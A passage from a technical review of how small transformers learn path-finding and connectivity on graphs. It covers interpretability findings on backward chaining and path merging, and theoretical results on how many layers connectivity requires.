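The registers come before the goal in the prompt and cannot attend to it, so they start from vertices unrelated to the goal. Across 1,000 trees, the register at position 36 usually started from vertex 6. It started from another vertex when 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared as the start of an edge. The tree builder numbers the vertices at random, so starting from vertex 6 amounts to starting at a random place in the tree.

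To check what the registers hold, the team used the attention patterns to work out which subpath each one should contain, then trained a probe to recover it after layer 4. The probe's F1 score was 0.93. They then replaced the registers' activations with those from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five and a large effect beyond that. The model evidently uses the registers for more distant goals, and the distance at which it starts using them agrees with the limit on the main climb.

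Maltoni and Ferrara point out that the original study does not identify the circuit that joins the pieces in the last two layers, and they did not find it either. They note that by joining paths, each layer can in principle double the distance covered, so six layers would be more than enough for a path of 15 edges.

The account also covers only one ordering of the edges, and the ordering affects the climbs because a register can only use edges listed before it. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled lists but analyzed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root, which shuffling almost never produces. *Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers*, the team's 2024 summary of the work, reports that with the order reversed the model climbs from the second token of all 15 edges. The 99.7% accuracy therefore comes mostly from prompts on which the team has only preliminary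 observations of the mechanism. The team also notes that they studied only one model in depth, and that others with the same design seemed, from their attention patterns, to use something like registers but not in exactly the same way.

### A rule of thumb about leaves

Replacing the registers' contents did not explain all of the model's choices on long paths. Heads 5 and 6 also favour non-leaf children of the current vertex. They attend to every edge except those leaving the current vertex, and each attended edge lowers the score of the vertex it enters and raises the score of the vertex it leaves. The scores of vertices already on the path also fall.

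When the model is at vertex 1 of the original two-arm tree, the heads skip 1→2 and 1→6. The edge 2→3 raises 2 and 6→7 raises 6, and nothing lowers either vertex. The vertices in the middle of each arm are raised by one edge and lowered by another, so they stay about level, while 9 is only lowered. The two legal moves end up highest but tied, so the rule doesn't indicate which arm leads to the goal.

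Brinkmann and colleagues used probes to read out the current vertex's children after layer 6 with an F1 score of 0.98, and the leaves among them with a score of 0.96. They found no sign of this information after layer 4.

A rule that ignores where the goal is can be right very often in these trees. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 vertices, which leaves two for side branches. At a fork on such a path, the wrong child is usually a leaf, and the model can avoid it without tracing back from the goal. High accuracy on the longest paths is therefore weak evidence of a long computation. Larger trees with long side branches would be a better test, because the rule would often fail to distinguish between the two children.

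The team also repeated the causal scrubbing test without replacing what the last two heads receive from the edges and registers. This recovered most of the model's performance at every path length. The result locates the unexplained part of the computation, but it does not show how much the merging and the rule of thumb each contribute.

### Whether the climb is a search

Going up a tree is much easier than going down. A vertex may have two children, and the right one to follow depends on what lies below them. But it has only one parent, so each look-up on the way up has one answer, and every upward route ends at the root.

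Maltoni and Ferrara measured the difference with a two-layer model that had no feed-forward networks. It learned to write the path from leaf to root with 99.7% accuracy in two passes through the training data, but reached 54% on the path from root to leaf after 50 passes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a simplified one-layer transformer. One head is enough to write the upward path. To produce the downward path, the model uses two heads, writing the upward path first and then reversing it. The six-layer model works out the upward path without writing it, which is why it needs the extra depth.

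Sheshadri and colleagues define search or planning as any iterative procedure that decides which action to take to achieve a goal, ideally one that works for many different goals. The climb meets that definition because it repeats one operation, starts from whichever leaf the prompt names and determines the next move. But the definition is broad enough that it would also cover following a chain of forwarding addresses. A climb up a tree involves no alternatives, whereas breadth-first and depth-first search have to handle several, some of which lead nowhere. Maltoni and Ferrara accordingly describe the climb as a simple solution that the model uses instead of a full search, and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* makes the same point about trees in general.

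The narrower definition of "search" seems better here. The main mechanism is a goal-directed chain of look-ups, limited by the number of layers. The registers extend its reach by running more look-ups in parallel, from starting points unrelated to the goal. The rule about leaves is not a search under either definition. Still, the climb shows that ordinary next-token training can produce a multi-step internal procedure that takes its goal as an input, which is part of what alignment researchers want to know.

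### Graphs with more than one way back

Adding the edge 8→4 to the two-arm graph breaks the simple climb, because vertex 4 then has two parents, 3 and 8. The steps back from 5 now lead to {4}, then {3, 8}, then {2, 7}, then {1, 6}. A model that kept only 8 at the second step would still reach 1 by way of 6, but its route would have five edges instead of four. To find the shorter route, it has to keep both branches and track which reaches 1 first. An edge into 4 from a vertex with no incoming edges would create a dead end in the backward direction too, and in graphs with loops a climb could keep revisiting the same vertices.

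Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second model, with four heads per layer, on graphs in which every vertex can reach every other. In its first three layers they found heads that copy the goal, then attend to edges one step before it, then to edges two steps before it, much as in the tree model. They also saw edges attending both to the edges that lead into them and to the edges that follow them, so the model may work in both directions. This evidence comes mainly from attention patterns on examples. In their 2024 summary, the tree researchers report that they trained similar models to find paths in directed graphs, but too many heads interacted for them to interpret the models by hand.

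Saparov and colleagues examined two models trained on more general directed graphs, using 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9. These models merge paths at many vertices at once, so they recorded which vertices on the correct path received information from which others. One model worked mostly backwards from the goal, while the other worked backwards in layers 1 and 4 and forwards in layers 2 and 3.

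## Searching from every vertex at once

Climbing back from the goal works on a tree because each vertex has only one parent. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers on directed acyclic graphs, in which a vertex can have several parents but no path returns to where it began. They concluded that the models search from every vertex in parallel and join the results, which covers long distances in few layers. There is good evidence that information moves through the models in this way, but weaker evidence that this accounts for their answers.

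### Training graphs that require a search

The models output only the next vertex on a path to the goal. If there are several paths, the next vertex on any of them counts as correct. This is the same task as finding the next step of a simple proof, where each edge is a rule such as "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded", the start is the known fact, and the goal is the statement to prove.

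Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating the graphs. In one, the naive distribution, they arranged the vertices in a line and gave each one between one and four parents, picked at random from the vertices before it. These graphs rarely require a deep search, because one step back from a vertex to a parent skips about half of the earlier vertices on average. Four or five steps are usually enough to get from the end of a 41-vertex line to the front, and extra parents create even shorter routes. A high lookahead also requires two long routes out of the start that share no other vertex, because the formula takes the shorter of the two lengths.

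For the star distribution, they varied the number and length of the arms. For the balanced distribution, they first chose the lookahead L, with every value equally likely. They then built a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and at least one competing chain of L or L + 1 edges from the same start. Finally, they added vertices and edges to disguise this layout. The highest possible lookahead is 20, because two separate chains of 20 edges and their shared start use all 41 vertices.

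The main experiment compared four models based on the design of GPT-2. Each had six layers with one attention head per layer and no causal mask, which normally stops a token from attending to later ones. Each model trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. The table gives their percentage accuracy on new graphs.

| Trained on | Naive | Star | Lookahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
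| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The model trained on naive graphs solved 99% of new naive graphs but only 26% of graphs with a lookahead of 5, which its training data rarely contained. Its accuracy then rose with lookahead, but only because guessing became easier. A graph has room for fewer arms when they are longer, and from a lookahead of 14 only two fit, so a guess is right about half the time.

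The model trained on the full balanced distribution was at least 96% accurate at every lookahead. The model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 still scored 99% at 13 and 96% at 14, but it fell to 84% at 15 and to about 50% from 17 onward. The architecture does not explain this drop, since the same six layers can handle a lookahead of 20 after training on it.

### Joining sets of reachable vertices

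In the procedure that Saparov and colleagues call path merging, the vector at each vertex's position stores the set of vertices the model has found reachable from that vertex so far. Each layer takes a vertex at the edge of this set and adds that vertex's own set. If both sets extend r edges, the joined set extends 2r edges. In the two-arm graph from earlier, with start 1 and goal 5, the sets would grow as follows.

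| After layer | Reachable from 1 | Reachable from 2 | Reachable from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 |
| 3 | 2 to 9 | 3, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 9 |

Layer 1 only reads the edges. Layer 2 adds the sets of vertices 2 and 6 to the set at vertex 1, and layer 3 adds the sets of 3 and 7, which by then extend to 5 and 9. The set at vertex 1 now contains the ends of both arms, so it isn't enough to choose between 2 and 6. The model also needs the sets at 2 and 6, and only the set at 2 contains the goal. A fourth layer could compare these two sets and choose 2.

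The climb that Brinkmann and colleagues found needs five layers for the same graph. The difference grows quickly with distance, because a climb covers at most L − 1 edges in L layers, while merging can cover 2^(L−1). For a path of 16 edges, a climb takes 17 layers, while merging takes five plus any needed to choose between the start's neighbours. But merging requires the model to do the same work at every vertex, including those irrelevant to the goal, and to store a set of vertices at each position instead of a single vertex.

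An attention head can find a set to merge by attending either to a position whose set shares a vertex with the current position's set, or to a vertex one edge beyond that set. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) analyses a similar pair of operations mathematically. One layer can perform many of these operations, so the steps of a chain combine like the branches of a binary tree instead of one after another.

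The sets can also run backwards, with each position storing the vertices that lead to it. The mostly backward model, which trained on lookaheads up to 20, shows the clearest sign of doubling. Each vertex on the correct path mostly received information from one vertex earlier on the path in layers 1 and 2, from two earlier in layer 3 and from four earlier in layer 4. These distances would extend the sets' reach from one edge to two, then four, then eight. The other model, which trained on lookaheads only up to 12, showed no such regular pattern.

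### Reconstructing the computation

To find these merges, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs the computation for one input at a time. It assumes no particular algorithm until the last of its five steps.

1. They run the model normally and then change its attention weights one at a time, either to zero or to the largest weight in the same row. Raising a weight matters because some heads attend to every token except one, and the small weight on that token carries the information.
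2. They mark a weight in the last layer as important if changing it lowers the score of the model's answer by more than 0.4. They mark a weight in an earlier layer if changing it has the same effect or clearly shifts an important weight in the last layer.
3. To find what drives each important weight, they replace one vertex number in the prompt with an unused one, or blank out the encoding of one position. They then check whether the match between the head's query and key changes.
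4. They rebuild the computation from the first layer upwards. They keep an operation only if the operations below it have already delivered the information it depends on, and they remove any operation with no route to the answer.
5. They sort the remaining operations into path merges and copies from vertices that are reachable from the start or the goal, and they discard the rest. An input counts as explained if an unbroken series of merges links every vertex on the path from start to goal to the last token in the last layer.

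The team applied this method to 2,000 new inputs, 100 from the naive distribution and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. In the model with the full balanced training, path merging explained between 92% and 99% of each group and about 96% overall. The method rarely found path merging in an untrained model with random weights, where it explained 5% of the naive graphs, 5% at a lookahead of 1 and none at higher lookaheads.

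Only 69–86% of the merges in the balanced model were maximal, joining the largest sets available at that layer. For example, a merge of vertex 2 into vertex 1 is not maximal if it uses a vector that stores only vertex 2 when one that stores both 2 and 3 is available. Doubling is therefore an upper limit that many merges do not reach. Saparov and colleagues argue that training did not push the model to make more maximal merges, because it has more layers than its longest examples require. The margin is narrow, however, since five layers cover 16 edges on the schedule above and six cover 32, so a lookahead of 20 already needs the sixth layer.

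They give the same reason for why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 fails on much deeper graphs. This explanation seems incomplete. At lookaheads of 17 to 19, 78–80% of that model's merges were maximal, compared with 84–86% in the model that solves these graphs. A gap of a few percentage points would have to explain the difference between guessing and near-perfect accuracy.

### What counts as explained

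The explained shares look less convincing next to the accuracy of the same models.

| Trained on | Lookahead | Correct | Explained by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, up to 20 | 18 | 97% | 93% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 18 | 53% | 86% |
| Naive | 4 | 93% | 97% |
| Naive | 5 | 26% | 88% |

Path merging can explain a high share of inputs even when the model's search fails. At a lookahead of 18, the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 is practically guessing, yet path merging explains 86% of the inputs. Saparov and colleagues do not say whether they excluded inputs that the model answered wrongly. Excluding them would not solve the problem, because nearly all of this model's correct answers at that lookahead must be lucky guesses. The measure does reflect some failures, as the explained share for the model trained on naive graphs drops to between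 43% and 67% from a lookahead of 9 onward.

This is because the criterion only requires information about every vertex on the correct path to reach the final position. The model does not have to use that information to make the right choice. In the two-arm graph, a final position that stores vertices 2 to 9 would satisfy the criterion whether the goal was 5 or 9, but it would not indicate which neighbour to choose. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* describes a hand-built transformer that includes a step for making this choice. One head collects the vertices within a certain distance of the goal, another collects the children of the current vertex, and the network combines the two. The extraction method does not isolate a step like this in the trained models.

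The method can also miss operations that matter. It changes one weight at a time, so two operations that can replace each other may both appear unimportant, and many small contributions may each fall below the threshold. Conversely, when no weight in the last layer passes the threshold, the method still marks the ones with the largest effect as important.

The discarded operations are a bigger concern. If a model used a shortcut that involved neither merging nor copying from reachable vertices, the fifth step would remove it before the count. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their models may use other algorithms or rules of thumb alongside path merging on some inputs. A stronger test would disable everything outside the reconstructed computation and check whether the model still answers correctly. Another would edit the set stored at one vertex, as Spies and colleagues edited connections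 in mazes, and check whether the answer changes as it should under path merging.

Even an explanation that passes such tests may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several algorithms matched its internal computation perfectly by a standard causal measure.

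A finding about one trained network may not hold for another, either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks learned to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the circuit responsible had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Saparov and colleagues' two models search in different directions, and the team suspects that the random starting weights determine the direction.

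### Path merging in other models and tasks

Path merging is easier in Saparov and colleagues' models than it would be in an ordinary language model. Their input vectors are one-hot, so every vertex number and every position has its own coordinate. A model can then store a set by adding vectors together without the members interfering with one another. Ordinary language models use learned vectors that overlap. Each layer also has only one head, which makes each merge easier to trace than in a model where several heads contribute to it.

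The missing causal mask probably matters most. With a mask, a position can use only the edges listed before it, which limits the register tokens in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly can determine reachability by joining paths in this way, but the proof requires full attention, without a causal mask. The masked models that Saparov and colleagues trained with learned vectors had similar trouble with larger graphs, but the team extracted circuits only from the simplified design.

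There are signs of doubling in masked models with several heads. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, trained such models to follow a chain of pointers through a sequence. Each step goes back to the last earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it, and the model must give the result of up to 16 steps. In a six-layer model working on 16 steps, heads in layers 2 to 6 attended to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 steps along the chain. This is close to doubling but, as in the graph models, not exact. The evidence consists of attention patterns, without interventions. The task is also easier because the chain has no branches and every pointer leads to an earlier token, so the mask never hides the next step.

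How far a model advances per layer seems to depend on what it learned in training. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, on a task that requires following edges for eight steps. The same trained model advanced mostly one vertex per loop on some walks and mostly two on others.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional 32-layer model to follow edges around a cycle of 16 vertices and used linear probes to look for the intermediate vertices. On four-step problems, the probes found nothing beyond the start in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate vertices and the answer then appeared between layers 26 and 30. This does not rule out path merging, because the probes read only the position just before the answer. If the model joined paths at other positions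 and copied the result across at the end, the probes would show the same sudden appearance.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer a partly rival account. Their models also have no causal mask, but they receive the graph as an adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever two vertices share an edge and a 1 for each vertex paired with itself. The models predict which pairs of vertices are connected. Row i of the matrix power A^k has non-zero entries exactly at the vertices within k edges of vertex i, the same set that path merging would store there. But one attention layer can multiply three such matrices, two when it compares positions and a third when it copies from them, so the radius can triple at each layer instead of doubling.

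Ye and colleagues also found that the trained weights split into two parts, one that computes these matrix powers and one that only counts each vertex's edges and predicts that two vertices with many edges are connected to each other. The training graphs determine how much the model relies on each part. Two-layer models trained on random graphs of 20 vertices were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they almost always made mistakes on graphs made of two separate chains or two separate, fully connected groups.

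A shortcut based on counting edges is neither a path merge nor a copy from a reachable vertex, so the fifth step of Saparov and colleagues' method would discard it. Their balanced training graphs make such a shortcut less useful, and the balanced model's high accuracy at every lookahead suggests that it doesn't depend on one. The model trained on naive graphs is more likely to do so. Like Ye and colleagues' two-layer models, it was almost perfect on new random graphs of the kind it was trained on and much worse on graphs built differently. The extraction method still counted 88% of inputs with a lookahead of 5 as explained by path merging.

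## How many layers connectivity requires

Path merging can double the distance it covers with each layer, so six layers were enough for the 41-vertex graphs that Saparov and colleagues used. Larger graphs can have longer paths, but a standard transformer has the same number of layers for every input. Theorists have therefore asked how depth must grow with the size of the graph, mostly for connectivity, because a yes-or-no question is easier to analyse than the choice of a next step. They have proved that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the graph's size is enough. For most kinds of transformer, however, the claim that this depth is necessary depends on unproven assumptions.

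### Why a fixed depth should fall short

The usual argument compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which pass bits through simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length.

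A transformer with a fixed number of layers is in this class if it stores each number in about log n bits for an input of length n. Its layers mostly add, multiply and average such numbers, and majority gates can do that arithmetic at a fixed depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that this holds even if the width (the length of the vector at each position) grows as a power of the input length.

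Reachability in directed graphs belongs to another class, NL. It contains the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length if it is allowed to guess. Some series of guesses must lead to "yes" exactly when "yes" is correct. To test reachability, the computer starts at the first vertex and repeatedly guesses which edge to follow. It has to remember only the current vertex and the number of steps so far, which takes about 40 bits for a graph of a million vertices.

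Reachability is also among the hardest problems in NL, because very simple circuits can turn any other problem in the class into a question about whether one vertex reaches another. If TC0 circuits could decide reachability, they could therefore solve every problem in NL. The unproved assumption is that they cannot (NL ⊄ TC0). Undirected graphs need the stronger assumption L ⊄ TC0, as the proof in *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) illustrates, because undirected connectivity is among the hardest problems in L, the class with the same memory limit but no guessing.

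Most theorists would be surprised if either assumption failed, but a proof seems far off. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong limits are unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three. The argument also concerns graphs that can grow without limit, so a transformer of fixed depth could still solve every graph up to some unspecified size.

### Doubling the path length every two layers

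Merrill and Sabharwal prove that logarithmic depth is enough by describing a transformer that does the job. It builds a table that records, for every pair of vertices i and j, whether a path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from i to j. Each new table comes from the one before by way of a midpoint k:

B_0(i, j) is true if i = j or there is an edge from i to j

C_(ℓ+1)(i, k, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true

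B_(ℓ+1)(i, j) is true if C_(ℓ+1)(i, k, j) is true for at least one k

In the two-arm graph from earlier, B_0 is true only for pairs joined by an edge and for each vertex paired with itself. B_1(1, 3) becomes true through the midpoint 2, and B_1(3, 5) through the midpoint 4. B_2(1, 5) then becomes true through the midpoint 3, so two rounds find the path of four edges. B_ℓ(6, 5) is false for every ℓ. The path length covered doubles each round, as in path merging, but here the transformer stores a true-or-false value for each pair instead of a set of vertices at each position.

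The prompt gives the graph as n² tokens, one for each pair of vertices, with a 1 wherever there is an edge. It then has n³ blank padding tokens, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end, followed by the two vertices in question. In one layer, each padding token attends to the two pairs it combines and computes C. In the next, each pair attends equally to the n padding tokens for its possible midpoints. If at least one of them holds "true", the average is above zero and B is true. That average can be as small as 1/n, so the model needs enough precision to distinguish 1/n from 0.

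The transformer also needs 17 layers at the beginning, mainly to identify which pair or triple each position stands for, and one at the end to read off the answer, for a total of 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. The same two middle layers repeat, so one set of weights works for graphs of every size, provided the model can run those layers more times on larger graphs.

For a model with a fixed number of layers d, this gives a graph size that it can certainly handle:

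n ≤ 2^((d−20)/2)

With 32 layers, the depth of some smaller language models, the exponent is 6 and the limit is 64 vertices. With 80 layers, as in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the exponent is 30 and the limit is 1,073,741,824 vertices. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 128 vertices and 2.1 billion instead. Both pairs are valid because the formula above allows for rounding the logarithm up, which changes nothing when n is an exact power of two.

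The billion-vertex figure accounts only for depth. A graph of 64 vertices needs 262,144 padding tokens, and one of a billion vertices would need about 10^27, so prompt length would become a problem long before the number of layers did. But for small graphs, the construction uses far more layers than necessary. It needs 30 layers for a graph of 41 vertices, whereas Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer models that chose next steps on graphs of that size. The formula therefore can't predict the graph size at which a real model will fail.

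This construction also differs from a normal language model in using averaging-hard attention, which divides all its weight equally among the best-matching tokens, and in having some heads without a causal mask. In a second paper, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal remove the need for unmasked heads by adding more padding. Each layer's work moves to a new block of tokens after the previous layer's block, so every token can see that whole earlier block despite the mask. They also show that padded transformers of logarithmic depth can solve every problem in NL. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), Svete, Merrill and colleagues extend the results on padded transformers to ordinary softmax attention, if its sharpness can change with the input length.

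### Tokens as machines, layers as rounds

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky reached logarithmic depth in a different way, by comparing transformers with massively parallel computation, a standard model of large computer clusters. The model divides an input of N words among many machines, each with room for only about N^δ words, where δ is less than 1. In each round, every machine performs any computation on the contents of its own memory and then sends messages to other machines. No machine may send or receive more than its memory can hold. The model measures an algorithm by its number of rounds and does not count local computation.

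In a transformer, each token position acts as a machine and its vector as the machine's memory. The feed-forward network does the local computation, attention delivers the messages, and each layer is a round. Delivery is the difficult part because an attention head returns an average of what it attends to, but a position may need several separate messages. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky solve this by encoding each message with redundant copies, so that the receiving position can recover all of its messages from their average. A transformer with R + 1 layers can then simulate an algorithm with R rounds.

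The width of that transformer grows roughly as N^(4δ), so the result is useful only for machines with less than about N^(1/4) words of memory. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) reduces the width to just above each machine's memory. Its construction sends each message in stages to smaller and smaller groups of machines that contain the destination, which increases the depth only by a constant factor.

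A known parallel algorithm finds the connected parts of an undirected graph in a logarithmic number of rounds. Translating it into a transformer gives a depth proportional to log D, where D is the largest diameter of any connected part. The depth depends more on the length of the paths than on the number of vertices, so a huge graph needs few layers if every vertex is a few steps from every other. Logarithmic depth is possible because attention can link any two positions directly. A graph neural network that sends messages only along edges needs a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size, unless its vectors are very wide.

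Directed graphs are harder for this method. Sanford and colleagues solve directed reachability and shortest paths in logarithmic depth only when the width grows faster than the square root of the input length, and they leave open whether padding tokens could replace that width. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that they can for reachability, using a fixed width and n³ padding tokens.

### One cycle or two

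The translation also works in the other direction. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky show that a cluster can imitate each layer of a transformer in a constant number of rounds, using one machine per token, another for each pair of tokens to compare their query and key, and more to pass the results on. A transformer that decided connectivity in very few layers would therefore yield a parallel algorithm with very few rounds. Many computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, because of a puzzle about cycles. With eight vertices, the two possible graphs look like this:

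One cycle: 1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 5 – 6 – 7 – 8 – back to 1

Two cycles: 1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – back to 1, and 5 – 6 – 7 – 8 – back to 5

Consider telling a single cycle of N vertices from two cycles of N/2 vertices each. Every vertex has two neighbours in both graphs, so counting edges does not help. If the vertices are numbered at random, short stretches of the two graphs also look alike. An algorithm has to follow a chain far enough to see whether it closes after N/2 vertices or after N. If each machine's memory is limited to N^δ words, with δ below 1, no single machine can hold that much of the graph when N is large. Machines can join their stretches and double their length each round, which takes about log N rounds. The one-cycle versus two-cycle conjecture is that, under this memory limit, no algorithm can use fewer rounds by more than a constant factor.

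If the conjecture is true, a narrow transformer that decides connectivity on graphs with a large diameter D needs depth that grows at least as fast as log D, the same rate as in the construction. Sanford and colleagues extend this lower bound to transformers with any polynomial number of blank tokens and to related problems such as detecting cycles.

The table shows what each theorem assumes. N is the length of the input, which is proportional to the number of vertices and edges, and ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. All the theorems allow about log N bits per number.

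| Theorem | Graphs | Depth | Width | Blank tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, enough | Directed or undirected, n vertices | 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ | Fixed | n³ | Averaging-hard, some heads masked |
| Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, enough | Undirected, diameter up to D | Order of log D | N^ε | None | Softmax, unmasked, about log log N heads |
| Sanford and colleagues, enough | Undirected | Order of log N | N^ε | Up to about N⁴ | Softmax, unmasked, fixed number of heads |
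| Sanford and colleagues, enough | Directed or undirected | Order of log N | Above √N | None | Softmax, unmasked, fixed number of heads |
| Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, necessary if the conjecture holds | Undirected, diameter up to D, with D at least N^ε | Order of log D | Width times heads up to D^(1−ε) | None | Softmax, masked or unmasked |
| Sanford and colleagues, necessary if the conjecture holds | Undirected | Order of log N | Width times heads up to N^ε | Any power of N | Softmax, masked or unmasked |

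The limit on width matters most in the lower bounds. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and Bechler-Speicher, 2025) shows that a fixed depth is enough for many graph problems once the width grows in proportion to the size of the graph. This is compatible with the circuit argument, which rules out fixed depth at any polynomial width, because the two make different assumptions about the feed-forward networks. The circuit argument restricts them to what small circuits of fixed depth can compute. The parallel-computing framework lets them compute any function of a single vector, so if a vector is wide enough to hold a summary of the whole graph, one network can do most of the computation.

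Small trained models tend to be too wide for the lower bound based on cycles to apply. Saparov and colleagues' simplified models, for example, used one-hot inputs and had a width greater than the number of vertices. The bound therefore cannot explain why such a model fails on a particular graph.

### Attempts to remove the assumptions

The circuit assumption was still unproved in October 2026, when *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used it as a premise. It is unavoidable for padded transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that fixed-depth transformers with averaging-hard attention and polynomial padding can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which a simple rule generates the circuits. Proving that no such transformer decides directed reachability is therefore equivalent to proving that uniform TC0 does not contain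 NL.

The cycle conjecture is similarly hard to prove. According to *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025), proving that even one efficiently solvable problem needs more than a constant number of rounds of parallel computation would separate the complexity classes P and NC1. Transformers with blank tokens can imitate these parallel algorithms, so an unconditional proof that their depth must grow with input size on such a problem would also separate P and NC1.

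Widely held beliefs about hardness can be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which many other results were based. It held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, which is only slightly faster than exponential. The theorems on connectivity do not use this hypothesis, but they depend on similar beliefs, supported largely by the absence of a better algorithm. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) mentions that OpenAI also proved that month that L = RL = BPL, which means that random choices add nothing to what a computer with logarithmic memory can do. Whether TC0 circuits can do everything such a computer can remains open.

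Keeping the number of bits per number constant as the input grows removes the circuit assumption. Svete and colleagues show that, with this fixed precision, padded transformers of fixed depth can solve only the problems in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute whether the number of ones in their input is odd, and connectivity is at least as hard. A fixed-depth transformer with fixed precision therefore cannot decide connectivity on graphs of every size. Logarithmic depth is still enough in this setting if the width also grows logarithmically, because the midpoint method uses only ANDs and ORs.

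Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, as this version assumes. But a 16-bit model fits the description with growing precision about as well when the prompt length is near 65,536, a common order of magnitude, because the base-2 logarithm of 65,536 is 16.

Other unconditional results cover very shallow models or different tasks. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can decide connectivity only if its width multiplied by its number of heads is almost proportional to the input length. For models with several layers, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a lower bound for sequential function composition, in which the prompt lists several functions and the model must apply them one after another. This resembles following a path on which every vertex has one outgoing edge. The proof treats the transformer as a group of players who exchange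 messages of limited size, and *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same method for a related look-up task.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the composition result to models that add many layers of linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention. When the task composes L functions and the model has L − 1 standard attention layers, the theorem guarantees that the model fails on some prompt of length at most (Hdp)^(4·16^L), where H is the number of heads, d the width of each head and p the number of bits. For L = 2, the exponent is 1,024. A real model might fail on much shorter prompts, but the theorem does not guarantee failure at any length a real prompt could reach.

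### From possible weights to trained ones

The constructions above show only that suitable weights exist, and Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky leave open a theory of how training finds them. Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that training can sometimes find such weights. For the pointer-following task described earlier, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough to follow k steps. Trained models came very close to this bound, with four layers following up to 4 steps, five layers up to 8 and six layers up to 16.

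Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar pattern in a task where the model tracks a running product of permutations of five objects. They trained models on 100 million sequences and measured the longest sequence on which each reached 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 that their theory requires when each layer can have its own weights. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven tokens to the length. They kept the best of several training runs for each model size, so the results show what training can achieve more than what is typical.

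Neither task involves choosing between branches, and neither experiment tested connectivity. Ye and colleagues found that the outcome for connectivity depends on the training graphs, which the expressivity theorems do not cover. The same gap exists for other kinds of search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* includes a proof that extra layers can exponentially increase how far a transformer looks ahead in depth-first search, but it also shows only that such weights exist, and training may not find them.

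A model that does learn to decide connectivity may also use a different method from the one in the proof. The trained models in the earlier sections cannot be running Merrill and Sabharwal's construction as written, because it stores intermediate results on n³ padding tokens and the models' prompts contain far fewer tokens than that.

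## Why larger graphs defeat training

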